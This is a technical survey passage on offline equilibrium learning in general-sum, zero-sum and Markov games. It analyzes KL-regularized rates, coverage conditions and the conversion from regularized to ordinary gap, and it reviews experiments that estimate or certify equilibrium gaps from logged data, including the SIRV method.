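The analysis splits a player's regularized gain into three terms. Write $\hat V$ for values in the estimated game and $\dagger$ for a best response to $\hat\pi_{-i}$. Then

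$$V_i^\dagger-V_i^{\hat\pi}=\underbrace{\big(\hat V_i^\dagger-\hat V_i^{\hat\pi}\big)}_{\text{optimization}}+\underbrace{\big(V_i^\dagger-\hat V_i^\dagger\big)}_{\text{best response}}+\underbrace{\big(\hat V_i^{\hat\pi}-V_i^{\hat\pi}\big)}_{\text{own policy}}.$$

The optimization term is zero because $\hat\pi$ is an exact equilibrium of the estimated game. For the rest, let $e(a)=\hat q(a)-q(a)$ be the error in the estimated reward of action $a$ against $\hat\pi_{-i}$. The own-policy term compares the same policy in two games, so the penalties cancel and leave $\sum_a\hat\pi_i(a)e(a)$. The best-response term is $W(q)-W(\hat q)$. The gradient of $W$ at $\hat q$ is the regularized best response to $\hat q$, which is $\hat\pi_i$ itself, and the curvature of $W$ is limited, so

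$$W(q)-W(\hat q)\ \le\ -\sum_a\hat\pi_i(a)\,e(a)+\frac\eta2\max_a e(a)^2.$$

In the total, the two sums cancel, and player $i$ can gain at most $\frac\eta2\max_a e(a)^2$.

Suppose each estimate is off by at most 0.01. A player who picks the action with the highest estimate can lose up to 0.02, because two errors of 0.01 can reverse the order of two actions whose values differ by that much. With $\eta=10$, a regularized player loses at most $5\cdot0.01^2=0.0005$ in regularized value. If the errors become ten times smaller, the first bound shrinks tenfold and the second a hundredfold. Least-squares errors shrink like $1/\sqrt n$, so the bound on the regularized loss, which depends on their squares, shrinks like $1/n$.

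A guarantee also needs a bound on $e(a)$ in terms of the log. The errors are averages over the opponents' learned policies, which the log may cover badly. The proof first replaces these policies with the reference. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, the softmax formula makes no action more than $e^\eta$ times as likely as under the reference, so the joint probability for $m-1$ opponents grows by at most $e^{\eta(m-1)}$. The proof rounds this up to $e^{\eta m}$. It then assumes reference-anchored coverage, meaning that for some finite $C_{\text{ref}}$

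$$\rho(x)\,(\pi_i',\pi_{-i}^{\text{ref}})(\mathbf a\mid x)\ \le\ C_{\text{ref}}\,d_D(x,\mathbf a)$$

for every player $i$, policy $\pi_i'$, context and joint action, where $\rho$ is the distribution of contexts. If the class $\mathcal F$ contains the true reward functions, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\mathrm{Gap}_\eta(\hat\pi)\ \lesssim\ \frac{m\,\eta\,C_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\eta m}\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{n}.$$

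### Why correlated policies lose the fast rate

GANE has to find a Nash equilibrium, which is intractable in general, so the same paper gives an efficient alternative, GAMD (General-sum Anchored Mirror Descent), designed to find a coarse correlated equilibrium of the estimated game. In each round, every player computes the expected reward of each action against the opponents' current policies. The player's next policy is the regularized best response to the average of these rewards over all rounds so far. The output policy picks one of the $T$ rounds at random and plays that round's joint policy. Players choose their actions independently within a round, but the shared random choice of round correlates those actions.

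This correlation breaks the cancellation. Suppose two players each have two actions, the output plays $(a_1,b_1)$ or $(a_2,b_2)$ with equal probability, and the payoff estimate is too high by $e$ for these two pairs and too low by $e$ for the other two. The policy's estimated value is then too high by $e$. A deviating player ignores the shared signal and faces each opposing action equally often, so the errors average to zero and the estimated value of every deviation is exact. The estimated gain from deviating is therefore too low by $e$, rather than by order $e^2$. If both players had mixed evenly and independently, the policy's estimated value would also have been exact.

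The bound for GAMD is, up to constants and logarithms,

$$\frac{m\,\eta}{T}+m\sqrt{\frac{e^{\eta m}\,C_{\text{ref}}}{n}}+\frac1n,$$

so about $\sqrt n$ rounds are enough to make the optimization error negligible. The slower rate comes from the correlated output and not from the equilibrium concept. GANE's product policy is also an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium and has a gap of order $1/n$, but it is hard to compute.

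### Zero-sum, Markov and potential games

For two-player zero-sum games, Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, analyze the same procedure of least squares followed by equilibrium computation. Payoffs lie between $-1$ and 1, and both players share one reference policy. The log must cover unilateral deviations from the regularized equilibrium $\pi^*$ instead of the reference. The coefficient $C_{\text{uni}}$ measures how much a disagreement between two functions in the class can grow from the log to such a deviation, much like the Bellman-error ratio. The regularized duality gap is then of order

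$$\frac{(\eta+\eta^3)\,C_{\text{uni}}\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The bound has no exponential factor because the proof never moves from the learned policy to the reference. It shows instead that the learned policy is close to the true equilibrium:

$$\|\hat\pi-\pi^*\|_1\ \le\ 2\eta\,\mathcal E,$$

where $\mathcal E$ is the largest error in the estimated reward of any action against an opponent who plays $\pi^*$. Errors that matter only when both players leave the equilibrium drop out, because in a zero-sum game they shift the two players' incentives by equal and opposite amounts. An earlier pessimistic analysis of these games had only reached $1/\sqrt n$. A self-play version replaces the exact equilibrium computation with $T$ rounds of policy updates, at the cost of an extra error. The constants in the proof put that error at $24\eta/\sqrt{T+1}$, so $\eta=23$ and an error of 0.1 take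 about 30 million rounds.

ROSE (Regularized Offline Sequential Equilibrium) extends this approach to zero-sum Markov games with $H$ steps. It works backwards from the last step. At each step, it fits the reward plus the next step's regularized value, then solves a regularized one-step game in each state. Under unilateral coverage of the regularized equilibrium, its stated bound is of order $(\eta H^5+\eta^3H^9)\,C_{\text{uni}}/n$, up to logarithms. SOS-MD (Sequential Offline Self-play Mirror Descent) replaces the equilibrium solver with $T$ rounds of self-play per step, which adds an error of order $\eta H^4/\sqrt T$.

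However, the theorem for ROSE requires

$$4H^2\Big(\eta+\log\frac1{p_{\min}}\Big)\le1,$$

where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest positive probability that the reference gives to any action. If the reference ever randomizes, $p_{\min}$ is at most 1/2 and the left side is at least $4\log2\approx2.8$, even for one step. The condition therefore holds only for deterministic references. The KL penalty then forces both players to copy the reference exactly, so there is nothing to learn and the regularized gap is zero without any data. The condition enters because the proof compares how often the learned policy and the equilibrium visit each state, and the ratio can multiply over $H$ steps. A sharper bound on the regularized values might remove the logarithm, but $\eta\le1/(4H^2)$ would still be very restrictive. For ten steps it allows at most 0.0025, which keeps every policy extremely close to the reference.

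Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Fast Rates in $\alpha$-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent*, consider one-step games with a potential function, a single function of the joint policy that tracks every player's incentives. In an $\alpha$-potential game, a player's gain from any deviation differs from the change in the potential by at most $\alpha$. Their idealized algorithm, ROPE, solves the same estimated game as GANE and has the same bound, with $e^{\eta(m-1)}$ in place of $e^{\eta m}$. The potential matters for computation. It allows a decentralized algorithm, OPMD, to approach a regularized Nash equilibrium, with an expected regularized gap of order

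$$\frac{m^{3/2}}{\sqrt T}+m\alpha+\frac{m\,\eta\,e^{\eta(m-1)}\,C_{\text{ref}}}{n},$$

up to logarithms. OPMD outputs the policy from one randomly chosen round and reveals which one it is. This is a product policy, so the errors cancel as they do for GANE. The bias $m\alpha$ does not shrink with more data, and with five players and $\alpha=0.05$ it is already 0.25. Every finite game is an $\alpha$-potential game for some $\alpha$, but the bound is useful only if $\alpha$ is small. Reaching the fast rate also takes about $n^2$ rounds, or $10^{12}$ for a million plays.

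### Is the older coverage condition circular?

Chen and Zhang introduced reference-anchored coverage because nobody can check standard unilateral coverage without already knowing the equilibrium, a problem they call the "Curse of the Unknown Optimum."

This is a practical obstacle, but it does not make the older theorems circular, because the coefficient appears only in their analysis. PNVI, SBSM and BCEL do not take it as an input, and neither does the algorithm in *Beyond Pessimism*, whose inputs are $\eta$, the logged data, the reference policy and the function class. Users of the older methods also have a computed bound on the gap, so they can check afterwards whether the data were sufficient.

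The new condition adds a check that can be done in advance. If the players in the log independently followed their reference policies, $C_{\text{ref}}$ is one divided by the smallest probability that any player's reference policy gives to an action. If each player has ten equally likely actions, $C_{\text{ref}}$ is 10, regardless of the number of players. If the logging distribution is unknown, the learner can try to estimate it.

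However, the new condition is not weaker. If the equilibrium policies of any $m-1$ players make no joint action more than $F$ times as likely as it is under the reference, then the log covers every deviation from the equilibrium with a density-ratio coefficient of at most $F\,C_{\text{ref}}$. Reference-anchored coverage therefore implies coverage of the regularized equilibrium, but with a coefficient that can be larger by the exponential factor.

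### What the fast rate says about the ordinary gap

*Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* compares its $1/n$ rate with the $1/\sqrt n$ rates of Cui and Du and of BCEL. The older bounds are for the ordinary gap, so comparing the rates requires a conversion.

Let $a$ be player $i$'s best action against $\hat\pi_{-i}$ in the ordinary game. Always playing $a$ has a KL divergence of $\log(1/\pi_i^{\text{ref}}(a))$ from the reference, so the best regularized value is at least

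$$q(a)-\frac1\eta\log\frac1{\pi_i^{\text{ref}}(a)}.$$

The regularized value of $\hat\pi$ is at most its ordinary value, because the penalty is never negative. Subtracting gives

$$\text{ordinary gain}\ \le\ \text{regularized gain}+\frac1\eta\log\frac1{\pi_i^{\text{ref}}(a)}.$$

If the reference never plays $a$, the bound is infinite, so a regularized gap of zero puts no limit on how much the player could gain by switching to $a$.

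If $\pi_i^{\text{ref}}(a)=0.1$ and we allow a bias of 0.1, $\eta$ must be about 23. GANE's factor $e^{\eta m}$ is then about $10^{20}$ for two players. Suppose both players have ten actions, the reference and the log are uniform, and the noise in the rewards has variance 1. Then $C_{\text{ref}}=10$, and the mean squared error of the 100 estimated rewards is about $100/n$ after $n$ plays. The table shows how many plays the proof requires for a regularized gap of 0.1, using its constant of $\eta/2$ per player and this mean squared error.

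| Bound on the opponent's density ratio | Value | Plays needed |
|---|---|---|
| $e^{\eta m}$, as in the theorem | $10^{20}$ | $2\cdot10^{25}$ |
| $e^{\eta(m-1)}$, as the proof requires | $10^{10}$ | $2\cdot10^{15}$ |
| $1/\pi^{\text{ref}}(a)$ | 10 | 2.3 million |

The last row uses the fact that a probability cannot exceed 1, which the theorem does not use. No policy can therefore make an action more than $1/\pi^{\text{ref}}(a)$ times as likely as the reference does. This removes the exponential dependence on $\eta$, but not the dependence on the number of players. With ten equally likely actions, the factor is $10^{m-1}$, or 10,000 for five players.

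ROPE and OPMD have the same problem as GANE, with a factor of $10^{10}$ for two players, and the same correction applies. The zero-sum bound avoids the exponential, but its explicit constant for each player's half of the gap is $2\eta+10\eta^3$, or about 122,000 for $\eta=23$. In the example, $C_{\text{uni}}=100$ if the class contains all payoff tables, and the bound requires about 24 billion plays. For ROSE, even the relaxed condition $\eta\le0.0025$ for ten steps would give a bias of about 920 at each step where the best deviation plays an action with reference probability 0.1, while the total reward over the ten steps is at most 10.

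Single-agent results suggest that the exponential factor is a known weakness of estimates made without pessimism. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) reports that methods without pessimism reach the $1/n$ rate if the log covers all policies, or with an exponential dependence on $\eta$ if it covers the reference policy. With pessimism, the dependence is polynomial and the log needs to cover only the best regularized policy. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) gives a single-decision example in which the estimate without pessimism fails under this weaker coverage, so regularization can replace pessimism only if the log covers more than the best regularized policy.

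For the ordinary gap to vanish, $\eta$ must grow with the amount of data, which slows convergence. With the corrected factor, the bound on the ordinary gap has the form $A/\eta+B\eta/n$. Choosing $\eta=\sqrt{An/B}$ minimizes it at $2\sqrt{AB/n}$, the usual $1/\sqrt n$ rate. The zero-sum bound contains $\eta^3$, so its best rate is only $n^{-1/4}$. With GANE's original factor, $\eta$ can be at most about $\ln(n)/m$. For two players and a million plays, this limit is 6.9, which leaves a bias of 1/3 per player. Halving that bias requires $10^{12}$ plays.

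The same change of rate appears in single-agent bandits with $K$ arms. The sample size for an error of $\varepsilon$ in regularized value, as *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* reports it, is of order

$$\frac{KC}{\varepsilon\,\max\{\varepsilon,1/\eta\}}.$$

The fast rate applies only when $\varepsilon$ is below $1/\eta$. For $\eta=23$ this threshold is 0.043, less than half the bias of 0.1 that this $\eta$ already allows.

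Someone who has the data can avoid coverage coefficients altogether. Suppose that with high probability every estimated reward is within $b$ of the truth. By the cancellation argument, a player's regularized gain is then at most $\eta b^2/2$. If the player has $K$ actions and a uniform reference, the ordinary gain is at most

$$\frac{\eta b^2}2+\frac{\log K}\eta,$$

which is a gap certificate. Its smallest value, at $\eta=\sqrt{2\log K}/b$, is $b\sqrt{2\log K}$. An ordinary equilibrium of the estimated game has a simpler certificate of $2b$, because only the value of the best deviation and the value of the policy itself can be wrong, each by at most $b$. With two actions, regularization lowers the certificate from $2b$ to $1.2b$, but with ten it raises it to $2.1b$.

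## Gap certificates in experiments (2020 to 2026)

The first experiments only estimated the gap from logged data, which is easier than bounding it. Later work added cautious ways of choosing an equilibrium. A certificate computed from logs, with its size reported over many games, did not appear until 2026, and then only for small one-step games.

### Estimating exploitability

Abe and Kaneko estimate the duality gap of a policy pair from the logged data. For each player, they estimate the reward that the best policy in a chosen class would get against the other player's fixed policy, and they add the two estimates.

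Both estimates concern policy pairs that did not produce the log. Importance sampling is very noisy over many steps, and a fitted Q-function is less noisy but biased if the fit is wrong. The doubly robust estimator combines the two. For a single step it is

$$\hat v(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{(s,\mathbf a,r)\in\mathcal D}\Big[\hat Q(s,\pi)+\hat w(s,\mathbf a)\big(r-\hat Q(s,\mathbf a)\big)\Big],$$

where $\hat w$ estimates how much more likely $\pi$ is to choose $\mathbf a$ than the logging policy. The second term corrects the model using its own errors on the log. If either $\hat Q$ or $\hat w$ is exact, the estimate has no bias, and otherwise the two errors multiply. If $\hat Q$ is off by 0.1 and the weights by 10%, the bias is at most about 0.01. Over several steps the weights become products of many ratios. A second estimator, called double reinforcement learning, avoids these products by comparing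 how often the policy and the log visit each state and joint action.

Abe and Kaneko prove that the error of the estimated gap shrinks like $\sqrt{\Upsilon^*/n}$, where $\Upsilon^*$ is the largest variance-like term over all policy pairs in the class. Those pairs include ones in which both players deviate, so the theorem requires more coverage than is needed to estimate the gap of one pair. The theorem also proves only that a constant and a sufficient sample size exist, without giving their values, so a user can't get from it a margin to add to the estimate.

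Their experiments use rock-paper-scissors, played for one or two rounds. In the two-round version, the result of the first round determines the payoffs in the second. The table shows the root-mean-square error of the estimated gap over 100 trials.

| Rounds | Logged episodes | Importance sampling | Fitted Q-function | Doubly robust | Double reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 0.085 | 0.0048 | 0.0036 | 0.0045 |
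| 1 | 1,000 | 0.044 | $3\cdot10^{-9}$ | $1\cdot10^{-9}$ | $3\cdot10^{-9}$ |
| 2 | 250 | 36.6 | 7.1 | 9.0 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 15.5 | 4.9 | 4.3 | 4.4 |

The tiny errors in the one-round game are probably due to its fixed payoffs, which leave no noise once the log contains all nine joint actions. The two-round game is a better test. With 250 episodes in that game, the doubly robust estimator was worse than the plain Q-function.

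Abe and Kaneko also select the policy pair with the smallest estimated gap. With 250 episodes of the one-round game, the pair selected using the doubly robust estimator had a true gap of 0.036, compared with 1.00 for the logging policies. In the two-round game, the gap only fell from 39.6 to about 20, although the candidates included a near-optimal pair. Detecting this shortfall required access to the true game. In a third game, a small version of soccer, the true gap was too hard to compute accurately, so Abe and Kaneko compared win rates instead.

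Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) use the same correction to compare AI models in *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning*. They treat the comparison as a zero-sum game in which each player picks a distribution over models and wants human judges to prefer its pick. The log contains judgments on only a few models per prompt, so they estimate the payoff table with a doubly robust correction. Errors in the fitted preference model then affect the gap of the learned equilibrium only at second order. Like Abe and Kaneko's, their result is a rate of convergence, not a bound for one dataset.

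*Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tests for equilibrium instead of estimating the gap. It works by placing imaginary bets against equilibrium as play goes on, and the winnings grow if the observed payoffs systematically violate the equilibrium conditions. Large winnings are evidence of a positive gap, but small winnings do not put an upper limit on it, because the violation may be too slight, or the record too short, for the winnings to grow large.

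### Empirical games without a simulator

In large games, analysts often work with an empirical game, a payoff table whose rows and columns are complete policies. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) is the standard way to build one. It estimates the payoffs of a few policies by simulation, finds an equilibrium of the table, trains a best response to it for each player, adds these responses to the table and repeats.

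With a simulator, one can certify the result. Let $\hat D$ be a player's estimated payoff table, $D$ the true one and $\Delta=\hat D-D$. If $(p,q)$ is an equilibrium of the estimated game, then no row earns more than $p$ against $q$ in $\hat D$, so the player's true gain from switching to row $i$ is

$$(Dq)_i-p^{\mathsf T}Dq\ \le\ p^{\mathsf T}\Delta q-(\Delta q)_i.$$

Each cell's error is weighted by how often the opponent plays that column. If both players have 20 policies and each uses three of them in equilibrium, only $60+60-9=111$ of the 400 cells matter. These are the cells played in equilibrium and those that one player can reach by deviating alone, as in unilateral coverage. In *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, bounds of this kind were four to six times tighter than one based on the largest error in the table. But the analyst there can compute an equilibrium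 first and simulate the relevant cells afterwards. The certificate also covers only deviations to policies in the table.

*Offline Equilibrium Finding* (2022) replaces the simulator with a model of the environment trained on the log, and can mix the resulting policy with one that imitates the log. A best response trained in such a model may exploit the model's mistakes. *Offline Fictitious Self-Play for Competitive Games* avoids a learned model by reweighting the log to imitate different opponents, and keeps the best responses away from actions missing from the log. This restriction makes learning more stable but rules out some deviations that a bound on the gap must include.

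Another approach accounts for uncertainty when choosing an equilibrium. According to Nguyen and Wellman, COPSRO, a 2025 method by Shao and colleagues, fills in a partly known payoff table using conservative value estimates and low-rank matrix completion. The completed entries are predictions, so a certificate based on them would also need a bound on the completion error.

Nguyen and Wellman (2026), in *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, train four neural networks on the log and treat their disagreement about rewards as a measure of uncertainty. Their algorithm, COffeE-PSRO, uses this measure in two places:

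- When it trains a new policy, it subtracts a penalty proportional to the disagreement. In some early training episodes the opponent plays at random and the policy learns only to keep the disagreement low, which favors policies whose deviations the log covers well.
- When it chooses a mixture of policies, it values deviations by the highest of the four predictions and the mixture itself by the lowest. This imitates BCEL, with four networks in place of a confidence set.

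The test game is a negotiation in which two players with private valuations divide five to seven items. Together, the items are worth about 17 points to a player on average. The table shows the sum of the players' gains from deviating, averaged over ten trials. All three methods use the same cautious rule to choose the final mixture.

| Log | COffeE-PSRO | Learned model only | Learned model plus imitation |
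|---|---|---|---|
| 500 episodes, random play | 3.98 | 4.88 | 3.79 |
| 1,000 episodes, random play | 2.12 | 3.68 | 2.92 |
| 2,000 episodes, random play | 1.40 | 2.79 | 2.65 |
| 500 episodes, equilibrium play | 1.96 | 2.11 | 2.65 |
| 1,000 episodes, equilibrium play | 1.22 | 1.01 | 1.98 |
| 2,000 episodes, equilibrium play | 0.64 | 0.96 | 1.82 |

Caution usually helped, but too much did harm. With 1,000 episodes of random play, raising the penalty weight from 4 to 6 increased the gap from 2.12 to 3.75. Imitation did worst on the logs of equilibrium play, which mix five equilibria. In a game that is not zero-sum, such a mixture may not be an equilibrium.

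None of these figures is a certificate. Four networks trained on the same log can agree and all be wrong, so their highest prediction is not an upper confidence bound. Nguyen and Wellman measured the gaps by training approximate best responses in the true game, so the true gaps may be larger. They also used the true game to set the penalty weights. Someone with only the log could run the algorithm but couldn't tune it this way or tell which row of the table applies.

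### Selective Interaction-Rank Validation

*Rank Without an Oracle*, from September 2026, computes an actual certificate. Its method, Selective Interaction-Rank Validation (SIRV), covers only coarse correlated equilibria, in one-step games with finitely many actions, known logging probabilities and payoffs between 0 and 1. The user wants to use the log to choose among payoff models with different interaction ranks, which limit how many players' actions can interact.

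Choosing the model with the lowest prediction error on held-out data, the usual criterion, can select the wrong model. Suppose a model omits a term of 0.2 that applies only when players 1 and 2 both choose action 1, and each does so independently 10% of the time in the log. The omission adds $0.2^2\cdot0.01=0.0004$ to the mean squared error on the log. If player 1 deviates to always choosing action 1, the omission adds 0.004, ten times as much.

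SIRV therefore tests the models on the distributions that matter for the gap:

1. Split the log into a training half and a calibration half.
2. On the training half, fit a payoff model of each rank and compute a coarse correlated equilibrium of each estimated game. The candidate policy is an even mixture of this equilibrium and the logging distribution.
3. Collect all candidate policies and all distributions that result when one player switches to a fixed action. With three ranks and three players who have two actions each, there are $3\cdot(1+6)=21$ of these targets.
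4. On the calibration half, compute confidence intervals for every model's mean squared prediction error under every target. The target set is the same for all models, so no model can look good by generating easy targets for itself.
5. Abstain if any target includes a joint action with zero logging probability, or if any interval's half-width exceeds 0.12. Otherwise score each model by its highest upper bound, and return the lowest rank whose score is within 0.002 of the best.

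In step 4, SIRV bounds the squared error separately for each joint action, then averages the bounds using the target's weights. It has two versions: SIRV-H, which uses Hoeffding's inequality, and SIRV-EB, which uses an empirical Bernstein bound that is narrower when the measured errors vary little. The training half fixes the models and targets, so the calibration half is fresh data for testing them.

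SIRV could remain valid without abstaining by giving an unlogged joint action the interval from 0 to 1 and reporting a looser certificate, much as BCEL reports a large estimated gap. It abstains because it is meant to compare all models on the full target set.

### The certificate and its proof

Let $q$ be a candidate policy and $q^{i,b}$ the distribution that results when player $i$ always plays $b$ instead. Write $\hat u_i$ for the model's prediction of player $i$'s payoff and $U_i(t)$ for the upper bound on its mean squared error under a target $t$. The certificate is

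$$C(q)=\widehat{\mathrm{Gap}}(q)+\max_i\sqrt{U_i(q)}+\max_{i,b}\sqrt{U_i(q^{i,b})},$$

where $\widehat{\mathrm{Gap}}(q)$ is the gap of $q$ in the estimated game. This first term is needed because half of $q$ is logged play, which need not be in equilibrium.

For the proof, take any player $i$ and action $b$, and let $u_i$ be the true payoff. Adding and subtracting the predictions gives

$$\mathbb E_{q^{i,b}}[u_i]-\mathbb E_q[u_i]=\big(\mathbb E_{q^{i,b}}[\hat u_i]-\mathbb E_q[\hat u_i]\big)+\mathbb E_{q^{i,b}}[u_i-\hat u_i]-\mathbb E_q[u_i-\hat u_i].$$

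The first bracket is at most the predicted gap. The other two terms are average prediction errors, and an average is at most the root mean square. The logged payoff $Y_i$ equals $u_i$ plus noise with mean zero, so the mean squared error against $Y_i$ is at least the mean squared error against $u_i$. Each error term is therefore at most $\sqrt{U_i}$ for its target whenever the confidence intervals hold, which they all do with probability at least $1-\delta$. Taking the maximum over players and actions completes the proof.

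The calibration data measure the model's error directly, so the argument, unlike BCEL's certificate, does not assume realizability (that the model class contains the true payoffs). This works because the game has one step and the log covers every target.

### How small the certificates were

The main experiment uses 10,240 random games with three players and two actions per player. It runs SIRV-EB twice on every combination of game, four kinds of log and three log sizes from 20,000 to 320,000 plays, with $\delta=0.05$. In a quarter of the runs, one player never varies its action in the log, and SIRV-EB returned no model in any of these 61,440 runs. It returned a model in 169,004 of the other 184,320 runs, or 91.7%. The rest all used "thin" logs, where each player takes its rarer action only 8% to 18% of the time. SIRV-EB returned a model for 41% of the thin logs with 20,000 plays and for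 all of those with 320,000.

In the runs where both versions returned a model, the median certificate was 0.267 for SIRV-EB and 0.464 for SIRV-H, the Hoeffding version. True payoffs in these games lie between 0.22 and 0.78, so no deviation can gain more than 0.56, and SIRV-H's median is close to uninformative. SIRV-EB certified a gap of at most 0.2 in 29% of the supported runs, and SIRV-H did so in none. No method certified a gap of 0.05 or less.

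The true gaps were much smaller than the certificates, with a median ratio of 0.28 for SIRV-EB. The paper also reports that no certificate failed in runs where all confidence intervals held. The theorem already guarantees this, so the result is more a test of the code than of the method.

To show where the slack comes from, suppose the log contains all eight joint actions equally often, the model is exact, and the model's predicted gap is zero. The first two columns of certificates follow from the paper's formulas. The last column comes from a simpler method that does not use the model's squared error. It applies Hoeffding's inequality to the average payoff of each joint action and doubles the margin. All three columns use only the calibration half.

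| Plays in the log | SIRV-H | SIRV-EB | Direct bound on payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| 320,000 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

Hoeffding's margin for the squared error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, so its square root shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, and halving the certificate takes sixteen times as much data. SIRV-EB improves faster, but it stays above 0.05 even under these ideal conditions. The squared error also includes the noise in the logged payoffs, which more data cannot remove and which adds about 0.023 to the certificate in these games. The direct bound avoids both problems. SIRV's certificate is therefore a loose bound on the gap in a game small enough to list every joint action, though SIRV also uses the squared errors to choose between models.

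### More noise and more players

A second experiment limits SIRV to ranks 1 and 2 in games whose true rank is 3. The noise varies by player and joint action and is up to five times as wide as before. The median certificate rises to 0.400, and only 0.65% of the returned certificates are 0.2 or lower. Noise alone accounts for roughly 0.07 of a typical certificate, and the wrong rank also contributes.

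A third experiment uses congestion games with up to eight players, who each choose one of two resources. The logs contain between 80,000 and 1.28 million plays. In the last three columns, regret is the true gap of the chosen candidate minus the smallest gap among the candidates.

| Players | SIRV-EB returns a model | Median certificate | Returned with certificate ≤ 0.30 | Regret, SIRV-EB | Regret, point estimates | Regret, error on the log |
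|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98.4% | 0.121 | 90.5% | 0.0012 | 0.0004 | 0.0151 |
| 5 | 73.7% | 0.173 | 56.9% | 0.0137 | 0.0002 | 0.0305 |
| 8 | 45.7% | 0.452 | 14.8% | 0.0300 | 0.0002 | 0.0480 |

The obstacle with eight players was data, since SIRV-EB needs enough plays of each of the 256 joint actions. Only the eight-player games with balanced logs and 1.28 million plays reached both a 90% return rate and a median certificate of at most 0.30. Computing time was not a problem, as the largest timed case took under four seconds.

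All of these games are synthetic, and *Rank Without an Oracle* names tests on real strategic logs as a remaining need.

### Why the certified method did not choose best

The "point estimates" column reports a method that scores models on the same targets but ignores uncertainty, never abstains, and provides no certificate. The method has the lowest average regret in all three games of the table, and it also beats SIRV-EB in the rank-3 games of the main experiment and in the second experiment.

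Much of the difference comes from abstention. When SIRV-EB abstains, the experiment uses the model with the lowest average error on the log, which is often a bad choice. With eight players, SIRV-EB abstains in 54% of the runs. If the fallback's regret in those runs equals its overall average of 0.048, they account for 0.026 of SIRV-EB's average regret of 0.030. SIRV-EB also abstains most often when logs are thin, which is where the fallback works worst, because error on logged play is then a poor guide to deviations.

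The common target set causes more abstentions than the certificate requires. In a test with five players and 320,000 plays, scoring each model only on its own candidate and the deviations from it raised the return rate from 71% to 89%. The median certificate hardly changed, and the average regret fell. However, the models are then no longer scored on the same targets.

In the second experiment, the model with the smaller worst-case prediction error had the smaller true gap in only 58% of the games where both quantities differed. SIRV's selection theorem is about prediction error, so it allows the method to return a model whose policy is further from equilibrium than another candidate's. SIRV-EB with its fallback still had lower average regret than selecting by error on the log, but it did worse in 26% of those games.

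### Returning a certificate and being wrong

SIRV guarantees that the probability of returning a model and giving it a false certificate is at most $\delta$. This is weaker than saying that at most a fraction $\delta$ of the returned certificates are false. By the definition of conditional probability,

$$\Pr[\text{false}\mid\text{returned}]\ \le\ \frac{\delta}{\Pr[\text{returned}]}.$$

With $\delta=0.05$ and the 41% return rate for small thin logs, the right side is $0.05/0.41$, or about 12%. A method that returned certificates for only 5% of datasets could be wrong every time and still satisfy the joint guarantee.

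Whether SIRV returns a model can be correlated with whether it is wrong about that model, because both depend on the same calibration data. If the errors in the calibration half vary unusually little, the empirical Bernstein interval is too narrow, which makes both events more likely. Using fresh data to decide whether to return a model would remove this dependence but leave less data for calibration.

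Methods that never abstain have the same problem when the user acts only on small certificates, as Steier recommends for single-agent learning. The chance of acting on a false certificate is still at most $\delta$, but if certificates are rarely small enough to act on, the fraction of these small certificates that are false may be much larger than $\delta$.
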